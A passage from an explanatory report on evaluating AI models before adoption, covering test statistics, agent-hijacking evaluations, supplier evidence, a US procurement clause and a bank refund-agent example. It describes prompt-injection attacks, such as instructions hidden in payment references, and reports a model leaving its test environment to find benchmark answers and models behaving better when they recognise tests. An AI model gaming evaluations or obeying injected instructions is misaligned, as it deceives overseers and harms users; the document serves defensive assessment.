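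Few developers publish a comparison like this, and it is better evidence than a promise that the company "filtered the data". But as Maier points out, it is an internal test that outsiders cannot check. The two scores also don't show how easily someone could restore the missing ability by training the released model further. An adopter should therefore treat Kimi K3.1 Pro as if it still had strong hacking ability.

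### How much a small test can establish

Many safety tests use only a few dozen cases. If the insurer sends its assistant 30 different hostile emails and none succeeds, the true success rate of such attacks could still be well above zero.

1. If each email has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − p)³⁰.
2. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%.
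3. Solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%.

If the behaviour being tested for never appears in 30 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate is 9.5%. If the true rate were higher than that, 30 trials without the behaviour would happen less than 5% of the time. More trials lower the bound, but slowly.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
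|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The same calculation applies to refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 exploit-development tasks, but if those tasks were a random sample of such work, it might still refuse up to about a quarter of it. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts on the simulated network, which is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3% to 45% (two-sided 95% interval).

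Even a low success rate matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a success rate of 9.5%, an attacker would need only ten attempts to have the same chance. Attempts can also be cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

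Real attempts are not fully independent, however. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described tests on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers tried to make it carry out five malicious tasks, and their average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the testers would almost certainly have succeeded at all five tasks within 25 attempts. At least one task must have hardly ever worked, however often they tried, so an adopter should calculate the risk for each task separately. The tasks also differ greatly in harm, since one was to send a harmless email and another was to steal a user's files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

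Attackers can also learn from failure, so the simple formula is too optimistic for the defender. When CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest success rate rose from 11% to 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated settings they weren't designed for. A model that resists every attack in an old collection may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks tailored to it.

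Testers who try many attacks and report the best one can overestimate its success rate. Suppose 31 attacks each have a true success rate of 5%, and testers try each one 20 times. There is about a 91% chance that at least one will, by luck, succeed in 15% or more of its tries. To avoid this, CAISI used one set of hijacking scenarios to choose the best attack and another to measure its success rate.

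### Why results may not carry over to real use

A developer's published results can overstate a model's ability, because the model may have memorised a public test or the developer may have chosen which results to publish. According to DeepSeek's figures, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as US models released two months earlier. When CAISI (2026) tested it with a set of benchmarks fixed in advance, some of them not public, it performed more like a model from eight months earlier. CAISI's comparison can't show whether memorised answers or a favourable choice of tests explains the difference, but either would mislead an adopter that relied on the developer's figures. A model may also find the answers during the test. Constantin reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3 left its test environment and looked for a benchmark's answers online.

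Some models recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, found that Kimi K3 recognised tests almost every time. If a model refuses partly because it has recognised a test, the measured refusal rate will overstate the protection an adopter gets. The group also found that the provider's filters, as well as the model itself, affected some of its refusal results, and that some measures of bad behaviour changed several-fold between two set-ups. One audit is thin evidence, but the group has published its logs so that others can check them.

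The adopter's choices also change the results. If the insurer's system prompt tells the assistant to follow any instructions it finds in claim documents, the assistant becomes easier to hijack. Adding a tool gives an attacker more to gain from the same weakness. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken trained refusals, so an insurer that tunes a model on old claims can no longer rely on tests of the original. Compression can also change the results, and many organisations run a compressed model to save money. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which its developer, Z.ai, also appears to run, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its set-up worked.

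### Tests an adopter can run itself

An adopter with a competent programmer can run some public benchmarks on its own system. Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, can run many of them.

| Measurement | Public benchmarks | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive | Specialist security teams. Most adopters should use published results |
| Refusal | HarmBench, StrongREJECT, and AgentHarm for agents with tools | Most adopters with a programmer |
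| Resistance to jailbreaks | JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT | Most adopters with a programmer, although published jailbreaks age quickly |
| Resistance to agent hijacking | AgentDojo | Any adopter that is building an agent |

The benchmarks for refusal and jailbreaks date from 2024, so current models may well have been trained on their questions. A good result therefore proves little, although a bad one is still a clear warning. AgentHarm may be the most useful of them for agents, because it tests malicious multi-step tasks, not just questions. GLM-5.2's results show how much the difference between tasks and questions can matter.

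AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich, tests for hijacking in four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. CAISI corrected errors in the benchmark, added tasks such as stealing a whole database, and published the improved version for anyone to use.

Published comparisons can help an adopter choose which model to test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but some models were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse was less common. US federal agencies may get further help,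 as NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to support testing when the government buys models for USAi, its AI service for federal staff.

No public benchmark contains the adopter's own instructions, records and tools, so the adopter should also write tests based on its misuse scenarios. The insurer could test the claims assistant as follows.

1. Copy the whole system, including the system prompt, tools and filters, then replace the customers' records with invented ones and disconnect real payments and email.
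2. Write a few hundred different hostile emails and documents, because ten repeats of the same 30 are not 300 independent trials.
3. Run each one several times, and count the serious outcomes separately from the trivial ones.
4. Include ordinary claims, to find out how often the safeguards block honest work.
5. Keep some of the tests private, and run them again whenever the model, prompt or tools change.

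If a provider hosts the model, the insurer should ask the provider for permission before testing it, since a burst of harmful requests could lead the provider to suspend the insurer's account.

If 2 of 300 hostile test emails get the assistant to disclose a record, the disclosure rate is 0.7%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 2.1%. If the insurer expects 1,000 hostile emails a year, and they are no more effective than its testers' emails, it should expect about 7 disclosures and plan for as many as 21. A better model or filter may lower the rate, and restricting the assistant's file access would limit the harm from each disclosure.

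## What can a supplier's documents and contract establish?

The insurer can measure how often hostile emails fool its claims assistant, but it can't inspect the supplier's data centre to see whether last year's prompts are still stored there. For questions like this, an adopter depends on the supplier's evidence and on what the contract allows it to do if that evidence is wrong.

### Grades of evidence

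The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually published when the model is released.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own statement | The supplier has committed itself to a claim, which may help in a legal dispute | Whether the claim is true |
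| A completed questionnaire | The supplier has answered specific questions, so the adopter can compare it with others | Whether the answers are accurate |
| A system card | What the developer tested on a named model, and the results it chose to publish | Unpublished tests, later versions, and the product a supplier built on the model |
| An audit certificate | An outside auditor found certain procedures or controls in place, within a stated scope | Anything outside the scope, and usually how well the model resists misuse |
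| An outside test | How a particular system behaved under particular attacks | Other attacks, later versions, and how the company handles data |

The order reflects how independent and direct the evidence is, but the best document depends on the question. An audit of a host's deletion procedures might help an insurer that wants to know how long the host keeps prompts, but CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 would not. A detailed system card can be more informative about jailbreaks than a certificate.

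Evidence is weak if bad suppliers can produce it as easily as good ones. Suppose 70% of suppliers delete prompts on time. All of them will say they do, and perhaps 80% of the others will too, by mistake or because their answer is out of date. Saying so then raises the probability that a supplier deletes prompts on time from 70% to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80), or about 74%. If an auditor would certify every supplier that deletes prompts on time but only a quarter of the others, a certificate raises the probability from 70% to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.25), or about 90%.

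Adopters also need to check which company and product a document covers. The small firm that sells the insurer its claims software may hand over the AI laboratory's system card. But the laboratory may have tested the model with filters that the firm does not use, and it will not have tested the firm's code.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire and registry

Suppliers answer much the same questions many times over if every customer sends its own list, as banks do with the FS-ISAC workbook. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that sets security standards for cloud computing, offers a common set of questions. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is a free spreadsheet of control objectives, which state what an organisation should achieve to keep an AI system secure and well governed. The first version had 243 objectives in 18 areas. Version 1.1 has 247, according to Virtualization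 Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

The AI-CAIQ questionnaire turns the objectives into questions. A supplier can use it to assess itself, and an adopter can use it to assess a supplier.

The matrix divides responsibility among five roles. In the insurer's case, the laboratory is the model provider, the small firm is the application provider and the insurer is the AI customer. The other two roles are the cloud company that supplies the computers and any firm that runs a platform for connecting and managing models. CSA publishes separate guidance for each role, which helps an adopter notice when a supplier has answered "yes" to a question about another company's work, such as how the laboratory protects the model from tampering.

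In October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched a programme that lets suppliers of AI services publish their results in a public registry called STAR. The alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the programme's levels.

| Listing | Who checks the supplier's answers |
|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | No outside auditor |
| Level 1, "Valid-AI-ted" badge | An automated system, with no outside auditor |
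| Level 2 | An independent assessor, who usually extends an existing security or AI audit |

CSA first offered the badge to cloud companies, using an AI system to grade their written answers. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* reported that CSA members could resubmit as often as they liked and other companies up to ten times, and that only the supplier received the detailed scores. If the same rules apply to AI services, a buyer who sees the badge cannot tell how many attempts the supplier needed, or whether it improved its security between attempts or just reworded its answers.

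Even at Level 2, an adopter should find out what the assessor examined. An assessor can confirm that a supplier tests its product for jailbreaks without measuring how many succeed.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is one of the credentials that suppliers cite most often. It covers a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it assesses the risks of its AI systems, considers their effects on people, chooses controls and corrects problems.

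The standard sets no maximum jailbreak success rate, so a certified company could release a model that is easy to misuse, provided it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedures. CSA makes a similar distinction when promoting its own programme. It says the ISO certificate shows that the management system exists, while the AI Controls Matrix adds specific security controls. A certificate may also cover only one division or product, so the insurer should ask for the scope statement and check that it includes the claims software.

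AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is closer to a test of the product. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for agents. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* that CSA began to recognise the standard in July 2026, and that companies in the STAR registry can now show that an outside assessor has examined their agents against it.

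The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Its 2025 text required outside testing against hostile inputs, including prompt injection, and guardrails against the use of an agent for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company could meet the guardrail requirement by building guardrails or documenting existing ones, so a supplier might be able to rely on the refusals that the laboratory had trained into the model. An adopter should ask for the test report as well as the certificate, since the report would show which attacks the assessor tried on which version.

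### What developers must tell companies that build on their models

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to suppliers and other companies that intend to build those models into AI systems. The documentation must be good enough for those companies to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties.

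An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable-use policy, the model's architecture and number of parameters, the inputs it accepts, its licence, how it connects to other software, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers may protect trade secrets. Those who signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to answer further requests from such companies, normally within 14 days.

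This list does not include the results of misuse tests. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them against attack and to document those tests for the regulator, but not for companies that build on the models. A supplier could therefore receive everything the law requires without learning how often jailbreaks succeed.

An insurer's right to the documentation also depends on how it adopts the model. If it builds its own assistant through an API, it would normally count as a company building on the model and could claim the documentation. If it buys finished claims software, the small firm has that right, and the insurer needs a contract term requiring the firm to pass the documents on. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from providing the documentation if they publish the parameters, architecture and usage information, unless the Act classes the model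 as a systemic risk. An insurer that hosts an exempt model may get only what the developer has chosen to publish.

### How much companies disclose

Voluntary disclosure is incomplete and varies widely between developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University researchers, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. In its December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had revised the indicators and the list of companies, so those changes may explain part of the fall. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. Without information about use, adopters have little evidence of how the models have been misused.

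Companies that make agents disclose even less about safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published by academic researchers in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them it found no published results from the company's own safety tests, and for 23 it found no information about outside testing. Only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it.

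A supplier that publishes nothing may still have run tests, and it may show the results to a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement, so the insurer should ask for them. If the supplier refuses even on those terms, the insurer is left to assume that the tests do not exist or went badly.

### The US government's contract clause

A supplier's documents describe a product at one moment, but a contract can require the supplier to keep the adopter informed and allow the adopter to do its own checks. One of the most detailed public examples is a clause on language models from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use. GSA announced the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's usual purchasing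 rules that lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts.

The clause applies when the government buys a product, such as a chatbot, agent or document tool, in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that a user accepts with a click.

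#### Testing and suspension

The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government can test the system as deployed and configured for its own users, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. This lets an agency test the filters, instructions and data connections its staff will use, which a developer's system card cannot cover.

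Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) noted that under GSA's June draft, the government could use benchmarks it did not have to disclose. Keeping benchmarks secret prevents developers from training their models on the questions, but a contractor that fails may not know what to fix.

The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problems (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

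#### Notice of changes

A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural limits, makes its output less truthful, worsens its performance or materially increases bias. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harmful effects the contractor found.

As Zava observes, the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the notice does not give advance warning. Suppose the insurer's contract had the same term, and an update raised the share of hostile emails that extract a customer's record from 0.7% to 5%. If the supplier noticed after 20 days and took the full seven to report it, the insurer would have been exposed to the higher rate for 27 days. At 1,000 hostile emails a year, about 74 would arrive in that time, and the insurer could expect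 3.7 disclosures instead of 0.5. A supplier that never tests its updates might not identify the change, so the insurer still has to rerun its own tests.

The clause gives more warning when a contractor replaces a model. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is a minor one. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor when it becomes available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave them 61 days. A customer that bought through an intermediary could have lost about a week of that notice.

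#### Duties that follow the data

The contractor must pass the clause's duties on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a language model that processes government data. A firm counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or otherwise handles that data. The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, must make best efforts to vet these firms, and must report a material violation within 72 hours.

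The clause also covers "government usage context", meaning records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. A log of questions can be sensitive even if no single question is. If staff at a trade ministry suddenly started asking about one country's steel tariffs, someone with the logs could guess what the ministry was planning. A private company faces the same risk when its lawyers start asking about a rival it intends to buy.

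When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and document the deletion in writing. This duty extends to backups, caches, search indexes and the weights of models fine-tuned for the government. However, the agency still has to trust the contractor's record.

For agents, contractors must provide a summary of the steps the system took, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers, as far as the system records them. An investigator could use the summary to find out whether a hijacked agent had opened files it did not need.

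#### Open-weight models

The clause distinguishes a "fully open" model, whose developer publishes its code and training data as well as its parameters, from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters but not the code and data. For fully open models or open-source components, contractors do not have to pass on the requirements about foreign origin, ownership or control, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. Popular Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 would not qualify because their developers keep the training data private.

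A developer that only posts a model's weights online, and never receives government data, appears to fall outside the definition of a subcontractor. A contractor that wants to run such a model on its own machines would do well to ask the contracting officer how the two rules apply together.

#### Objections and changes

GSA arrived at this text after two rounds of public comment. Its first draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for "any lawful" purpose, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It would also have barred a system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. Suppliers often use such policies to block misuse that is not clearly illegal, so the rule could have removed a safeguard. The June draft dropped the refusal rule, according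 to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), and narrowed the licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

More than 75 comments followed over the summer, many about who should be responsible for a model. Nvidia argued that the June draft put duties on publishers of open models that might never receive government data. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it did not control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, similarly said in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality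 or stop the model's provider from having people review content.

These objections have some merit, because a small firm that buys access to a large laboratory's model can't order the laboratory to change its filters. But if neither company accepts responsibility, the adopter bears the risk and has even less control than either of them.

GSA attached the duties to whoever handles government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, had also wanted the clause to depend on the amount and sensitivity of the data, but the clause's scope depends only on whether a model handles government data. GSA did not grant Palantir's request to release main contractors from responsibility, though it softened several of their duties to "best efforts". It also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning a system after a termination for cause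 at 25% of the affected order.

Another dispute concerned "unbiased AI principles", a requirement from a July 2025 executive order. GSA removed most of this language and now asks for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the result a significant improvement, but warned that officials could still use it to put political pressure on suppliers (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. A supplier would have trouble testing for such content in advance.

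### Terms for a private contract

Few private adopters have the US government's bargaining power, but they can use the clause as a starting point and tighten its weaker terms.

| Term in the clause | Its weak point | What the insurer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the deployed system | The contractor need only make best efforts to provide the tools | Written permission and a working test account before it signs |
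| Seven-day notice of weaker guardrails | The period starts when the supplier identifies the change | Advance notice of planned changes as well |
| Time to try a replacement model | Weaker if another company controls the retirement date | A copy of that company's notice, and the right to leave if the new model fails |
| Deletion at the end | The customer sees only a record | A sample record, and deletion at regular intervals during the contract |
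| Suspension at any time | Work stops if nothing else can do it | No charges during suspension, and staff who can still process claims by hand |

The insurer should also add contract terms on training, retention and who may read its prompts, because the supplier can change its standard policies. A right to compensation may be worth little if the supplier files for bankruptcy, as Character.AI did in October 2026, so regularly deleting the data protects the insurer better.

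## How do the findings become a decision?

By this stage an adopter has a risk tier, a data rating, a list of misuse scenarios, test results and the supplier's documents. Someone must then compare the remaining risk with the risk the organisation will accept. This usually leads to one of four outcomes, shown here with examples from the insurer.

| Outcome | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The residual risk is acceptable as the system stands | A spelling aid for the press office |
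| Approve with conditions | The risk is acceptable only with particular safeguards | A claims assistant that can open only the current claim |
| Pilot | Only real use can settle how large the risk is, and failures would be small and reversible | An agent that settles windscreen claims under $200 in one region |
| Refuse | No affordable safeguard makes the risk acceptable | An assistant that reads every claim and can email anyone |

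A pilot needs an end date, a cap on losses and a written rule for which results would justify a full launch. Otherwise, it can become permanent without anyone approving it. A pilot is the wrong choice when a single failure would be unacceptable, as with the laboratory whose chemistry model might help someone make a poison.

### Who signs

The manager who wants a system usually understands its benefits best, but also has the most reason to play down its risks. Someone else should accept the remaining risk, preferably a person who would bear the financial or legal consequences if things went wrong. California's requirement for signatures from the agency above follows this principle.

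The signed record should name the model version, the tools and data it can use, the conditions, the remaining risk and the next review date.

### Limits and trade-offs

An organisation can weigh some findings against each other, such as accepting slower answers in return for a lower price. Other findings are limits that no benefit can offset. The organisation can tell the two apart by asking whether any saving would persuade it to accept the problem. A bank might pay slightly more fraudulent refunds if the agent saved enough staff time, but it would not let customers read each other's statements, however much the agent saved.

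The organisation should write down its limits before it sees the test results, because people who favour a product will be tempted to relax any limit it fails. It should also keep the list of limits short. If every preference becomes a limit, no product will pass, and staff will start to grant exceptions.

### A worked example: a bank's refund agent

Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer customers' questions in its mobile app. The agent would read account records and start refunds of fees and disputed card payments. The bank is considering a closed model, which it would reach through the developer's API, and an open-weight model, which it would run on its own servers.

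The bank sets four limits:

1. The agent must not show one customer another customer's records.
2. Nobody outside the bank may train a model on its customers' data.
3. Staff must be able to stop the agent immediately.
4. The agent must not add more than $50,000 a year to refund fraud.

It will weigh everything else, including running costs and the quality of the answers.

The agent deals with customers, which puts it at level 3 in FS-ISAC's workbook. It also handles sensitive data and can carry out transactions, so ARC would place it in the high tier. Both candidates get the same ratings because the ratings depend on how the agent will be used.

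The bank rates account records high for confidentiality and integrity and moderate for availability, so their overall FIPS 199 rating is high. The API provider would keep prompts for 30 days. With the open-weight model, no outside company would hold the records, but the bank would have to protect its own logs and backups.

**Misuse scenarios.** The bank concentrates on three:

- A customer invents a complaint to get a refund.
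- A stranger sends a customer one cent and writes instructions for the agent in the payment reference, which the agent later reads along with the customer's other transactions.
- An intruder, or a dishonest employee of whoever runs the model, copies the stored conversations.

The bank builds a copy of the system with invented customers and tests each model on 600 false refund requests and 600 hostile payment references.

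| Successful attacks | Closed model by API | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| False refund requests | 9 of 600 (1.5%) | 24 of 600 (4%) |
| Payment references that exposed another customer's record | 3 of 600 (0.5%) | 12 of 600 (2%) |

The closed model did better on both tests. The gap in false refunds is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 4.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But both models break the first limit, because each exposed other customers' records.

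The bank expects 10,000 false requests a year, averaging $300, and its human staff wrongly pay 1% of them. The closed model would add 10,000 × (1.5% − 1%) × $300, or $15,000, to annual fraud losses, and the open-weight model would add $90,000. The true share of false requests that the closed model pays could plausibly be as high as 2.8%, which would raise its added loss to $54,000. So neither model is safely within the fraud limit without further safeguards.

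**Supplier evidence.** The API provider offers a system card, an audit report that covers deletion, and a contract that bans training on the bank's data and lets the bank suspend use. The open-weight model's developer offers only public documentation and has no contract with the bank. But the bank can check for itself that no data leaves its servers, and the model won't change unless the bank changes it.

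| Matter | Better candidate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Open-weight | No outside company stores the conversations |
| Resistance to misuse | Closed | Fewer attacks succeeded |
| Monitoring for misuse | Closed | The provider watches for attacks across many customers |
| Control over changes | Open-weight | The bank decides when to update |
| Help when something fails | Closed | The provider has contractual duties |
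| Running cost | Open-weight | It costs $60,000 a year less, including the engineers |

#### Conditions and their effect

The bank rates each scenario low if the added loss is below $10,000 a year, moderate up to $50,000 and high above that. It also rates any known way to reach another customer's records as high. It then considers four conditions for the closed model.

| Condition | Scenario | Rating before | Rating after |
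|---|---|---|---|
| **Separated data access:** the bank's software identifies the customer from the login and gives the agent only that customer's records | Hostile payment reference | High | Low |
| **Refund limit and human approval:** the agent can refund up to $50, and a member of staff decides anything larger | False refund request | High | Moderate |
| **Less data:** software removes names and account numbers before a request leaves the bank | Theft of stored conversations | High | Moderate |
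| **Logging:** the bank records what the agent read and did, and staff recheck a sample of refunds | All three | No change | No change |

Separated access works even when the model follows a hidden instruction, because the software won't return another customer's record for any request the model makes. The bank repeats its 600 hostile references and none exposes a record. From that test alone, the attack's success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%, so the access code, which engineers can inspect, is stronger evidence. The attack might still make the agent show a customer a fraudster's telephone number, so the bank also blocks any telephone number that isn't on its own list.

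To estimate the effect of the refund limit, suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 false requests are for $50 or less and average $30. Staff still decide the other 4,000, which add no new loss if staff check them as carefully as before. On the small requests, the closed model adds $900 a year in losses (6,000 × 0.5% × $30), and the open-weight model adds $5,400.

Instant refunds may also attract more fraud. If the number of small false requests rose tenfold, the closed model would add $25,200 a year and the open-weight model $70,200. Even at the plausible upper rate of 2.8%, the closed model would add $48,600, which is just within the limit.

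In that case the bank would lose $45,000 more to fraud with the open-weight model than with the closed one, but the open-weight model costs $60,000 less to run. It would be cheaper overall, but the bank rejects it because the fraud loss of $70,200 is above the bank's limit. A lower refund limit or a better filter could make the open-weight model acceptable, but the bank would have to test that version too.

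Logging lets the bank check whether the other conditions are working and gives investigators records to examine after an incident, but it does not change any rating by itself.

These conditions lower the closed model's highest scenario rating from high to moderate. The tier stays high because the agent still handles account records and needs close monitoring. The head of fraud and the chief information security officer sign, and the bank starts a three-month pilot with 5% of its customers.

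The pilot is far too small to measure how often small false requests succeed, because at the expected rate about 75 would arrive and roughly one would succeed. But if 750 arrived, the bank would know that the agent was attracting fraud. If a law or an existing contract had barred the bank from sending records to an outside provider, the bank would have had to reject the closed model at the start, however well it did in the tests.

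### What should reopen the decision

An approval applies to the system that the organisation examined, so the organisation should agree in advance which events will reopen it.

| Event | Example at the bank | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces the model, or the bank compresses or retrains its own | All the hostile tests |
| New tool or data source | The agent can now change a customer's address | The tier, the data review and the scenarios |
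| Weakened safeguard | Managers raise the refund limit from $50 to $200 | The loss estimate and the tests that relied on the limit |
| Incident | Someone hijacks the agent, or another bank's agent that uses the same model | The scenario that failed, with the agent's related powers switched off meanwhile |
| New terms or a new owner | The provider extends storage from 30 days to a year | The data review |

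A new tool can be more dangerous combined with existing tools than it is alone. An agent that can change a customer's address and order a replacement card could send the card to a thief, even though each action is routine by itself.

Gradual changes are easy to miss. If managers raise the refund limit by $25 six times, each step looks minor, but the limit has gone from $50 to $200. Reviewers should therefore compare the system with the version the organisation originally approved, not last month's.

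The bank also needs a fixed review date, because attackers' tools improve even if its own system stays the same. In August 2026 Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the US Department of Transportation, said that models' capabilities were doubling roughly every seven months (Bennet, 2026, *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*). At that pace, a fraudster could have a far more capable model a year after the bank's tests.

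### Government restrictions on DeepSeek

The bank judged candidate models by their behaviour and where its data would go, but some governments have ruled out models because of who made them. In February 2025, South Korea restricted products from the Chinese company DeepSeek on government computers, citing data collection and possible leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

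In a broader order dated 24 July 2026, which became public in October, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, but not national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Private businesses may still use DeepSeek, but those that sell software to civilian agencies must keep it out of that software.

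DHS's main argument concerns data. Woollacott (2026) explains in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has broad legal powers to access private companies' systems. Staff who use DeepSeek's own service give it personal details when they create an account, and may put sensitive information in their prompts. This is a good reason to keep government records out of the app, but it doesn't apply to a copy of the model running on an agency's own isolated servers.

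The order also covers such copies. DHS's other argument is that the models may contain malware or security flaws. Woollacott mentions research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are a reason to avoid the app, but an agency that downloads only the weights doesn't install it. The agency would still need to inspect the software it uses to run the model, because that software can contain malicious code.

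American products can also have data-flow problems, and an organisation can sometimes solve them by attaching conditions to a product's use. The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant in April 2024 because congressional data might reach cloud services it had not approved. In September 2025 it announced plans to introduce Copilot with extra legal and data protections, as TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* recounts. By contrast, the DHS order bans DeepSeek by default, though agencies can apply for exceptions. China's foreign ministry responded to the ban by accusing Washington of stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade.

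### Why companies adopt Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. After a seven-month inquiry, they concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems. They examined the property rental company Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

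Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* quotes Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, calling Qwen "fast and cheap". DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies said they had never paid a Chinese developer.

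Another attraction is that a company can adapt a downloaded model to its own records and keep running it even if the developer later changes the terms for new versions. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Many tasks don't need the best model, though, and the Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick advised companies to consider whether they need frontier models for all their uses of AI (TechTarget).

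In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that companies will always ignore security for a lower initial cost.

### What self-hosting does and does not solve

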